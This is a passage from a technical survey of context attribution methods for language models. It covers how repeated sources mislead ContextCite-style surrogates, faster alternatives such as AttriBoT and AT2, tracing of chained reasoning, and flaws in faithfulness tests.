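Random removal does better because a quarter of the reduced contexts lack both copies. When the first copy is present, the average log-odds are 2.94. When it is absent, they are 2.94 half the time and −2.94 the other half, so they average 0. Without the LASSO penalty, each copy therefore gets a weight of 2.94. The surrogate correctly identifies both copies as important, but it also predicts that removing one would lower the probability from 0.99 to 0.81, when the actual probability would not change.

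More copies of the sentence make this worse. With five, each copy matters only if the other four are removed, and its weight shrinks to $5.89 / 16 = 0.37$. Only one in 32 random contexts lacks all five, and about 36% of sets of 32 contain no such context. ContextCite then has no evidence that the sentence mattered. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest testing the surrogate on a few extra removals before trusting it, but these could easily miss the problem because they too may never remove all five copies.

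Greedy rationalization would select one copy and stop. That copy is a sufficient rationale, but readers could wrongly take the other copy to be irrelevant.

Shapley values divide the whole effect among the copies, so each of the five copies in the log-odds example gets $5.89 / 5 = 1.18$. Calculating them exactly requires evaluating every subset of sources, or 1,024 subsets for ten documents. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that this is feasible only for small numbers of documents, and that it is unrealistic to treat documents retrieved for the same query as independent because they tend to overlap.

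*MaxShapley* (2025) avoids sampling subsets by using a simpler measure of value. A language model scores the sources, and the value of a group is the score of its best member. If three sources score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on one point of the answer, all three share the first 0.3 equally and the top two share the remaining 0.6, so they get 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Sorting the scores makes this exact calculation fast even for many sources. The method is designed to divide credit fairly among a search engine's information providers. It uses only the question, the sources and the finished answer, so a useful source can receive credit even if the model that wrote the answer ignored it.

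Repeated facts also distort the data used to test attribution. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines long documents with text and charts. One existing procedure for building test questions masks each element of a page, selects the one whose removal makes the answer least likely, and discards ambiguous cases. The procedure kept 78 of 115 questions (68%) whose fact appeared once on the page, but only 11 of 30 (37%) whose fact had a copy. A benchmark built this way contains too few of the cases where removal is most misleading. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) instead adds near-duplicate passages to prompts to test whether a method splits the credit among the copies or gives it to one.

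### Reducing the number of model calls

Several methods accept removing one source at a time as the goal and try to make it cheaper. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine three shortcuts for a model with 70 billion parameters:

- The program stores the calculations for the text before the removed source and reuses them. This made the process about 1.6 times as fast.
- It removes whole paragraphs first and then tests sentences only in the most influential ones. For ten paragraphs of ten sentences, keeping the best two reduces 100 removals to 30. The effect of removing a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' effects.
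- A smaller model from the same family computes the scores for the large model's response. The correlation with the large model's own scores was 0.94 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for one with 1 billion.

Together, the shortcuts can make attribution over 300 times as fast, so that it takes a thirtieth of the time needed to generate the response. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel report much better trade-offs between speed and accuracy than ContextCite's, but they define accuracy as agreement with the scores from removing one source at a time. By this standard, zero is the correct score for each of two copies of a sentence, because removing one leaves the other. The paragraph step doesn't solve this problem. If both copies are in one paragraph, removing the paragraph reveals their joint effect, but the sentence step then gives each copy a zero.

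Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate the same scores with a number of model calls that doesn't depend on context length. Their algorithm fades sources out gradually instead of removing them, calculates how the output responds to fading random mixtures of sources, and combines the results into an estimate for each source. This guarantee holds only if the higher-order effects of fading shrink quickly enough. Each call also takes more computation than an ordinary pass. They tested the algorithm on one prompt with 12 passages and a model with 1 billion parameters, and acknowledge that removing the 12 passages one at a time may be faster at this size.

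Other methods still remove sources at random. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, choose each new removal based on earlier results, so that more calls go to promising sources. They report up to 30% fewer calls for attributions of the same or better quality.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, pay most of the cost in advance. Their method, AT2, scores a source $s$ by adding up the attention it receives from every head, with a learned coefficient $\theta_h$ for each head:

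$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, A_h(s)$$

Learning AT2's coefficients takes about 64,000 passes, with 32 random removals for each of 2,000 examples. After that, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of a single pass. The initial learning takes as much computation as applying ContextCite to 2,000 responses, so AT2 is worthwhile only for a model in regular use. AT2 performed about as well as fitting a new surrogate with many removals for each response, even with Phi-3.5-mini, for which averaging the attention of all heads worked badly. Attention weights can therefore predict the effects of removal well once a program has learned which heads are informative.

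*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes scores by tracing changes backwards through the network. The scores have a sign, so they can show that a word made the response less likely. In tests with a fact hidden in a long text, DeltaTrace's recall was 5.67 to 24.33 points higher than that of FlashTrace, an earlier method.

### Answers that build on earlier statements

When ContextCite explains a statement, it holds the earlier part of the response fixed. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues describe how this can hide a source. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." from an article that gives the year of birth. Removing the sentence with the birth year from the article hardly affects the second statement, because the year is still in the first statement. ContextCite may then find no source for the age, even though it comes from the article.

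*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* traces influence along such chains. If the age gets 80% of its influence from the generated year, and the year gets 90% of its influence from the article, the article contributes $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ to the age by this route. The paper reports that this method gave consistently more faithful explanations than counting only direct influence, across several models, datasets and scoring methods.

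*Tokengeist* (2026) applies a similar idea to long conversations with assistants that use tools. It finds the sources of a statement, then the sources of those sources, and so on back to the original information. With ContextCite scoring and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, tracing in steps raised the share of original sources found from 41.6% to 85.7%. F1 for the individual links in the chain rose from 38.6 to 67.0. Each use of ContextCite took 64 passes over the conversation, so a chain with five statements to explain would take 320.

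Models that write out their reasoning before answering produce especially long chains. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how each step of the reasoning affects the probability of later ones, using a number of passes proportional to the number of steps. When steps were removed in order of their scores, the models' behaviour matched the predictions more closely than with other methods, across five datasets and four models. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) found that a few sentences have an outsized influence on the rest of the reasoning, typically those in which the model plans or backtracks.

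### Testing explanations of long answers

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) presents the two tests from ContextCite as the existing ways to evaluate context attribution. Both can give wrong results when the context repeats information. If the highest-scoring source has a copy, removing only that source causes no drop, so a correct attribution fails the test with $k = 1$. It passes with $k = 2$ if the copy has the second-highest score.

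Both tests also measure the probability of the statement's exact wording. After a removal, a model might make the same claim in other words, and the fall in probability would exaggerate the effect. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* therefore has the model write new answers. One uses only the selected sentences $x_S$, and the other uses everything else. A separate model then estimates how strongly each new answer implies the original statement $y_T$:

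$$\mathcal{S} = F\big(\text{LLM}(x_S),\, y_T\big), \qquad \mathcal{C} = F\big(\text{LLM}(x \setminus x_S),\, y_T\big)$$

A good selection has a high $\mathcal{S}$ (sufficiency) and a low $\mathcal{C}$ (comprehensiveness), because these scores, unlike those in ERASER, are not drops. If the selected sentences score 0.9 and the rest score 0.6, the gap between $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{C}$ is 0.3. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* found that $\mathcal{C}$ limits every method, because a model can fill in the removed facts from memory. A small gap can therefore mean that the selection is wrong, that the context repeats the fact, or that the model had already learned it.

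Tests that keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score can favor methods that give higher scores overall. If one method gives all ten words of a text a score of 0.8, the test keeps eight words on average. If another gives two words 0.8 and the other eight 0.1, the test keeps 2.4 on average. The first method will usually preserve the model's output better, even though it gives every word the same score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by making the methods keep the same amount of text before comparing them.
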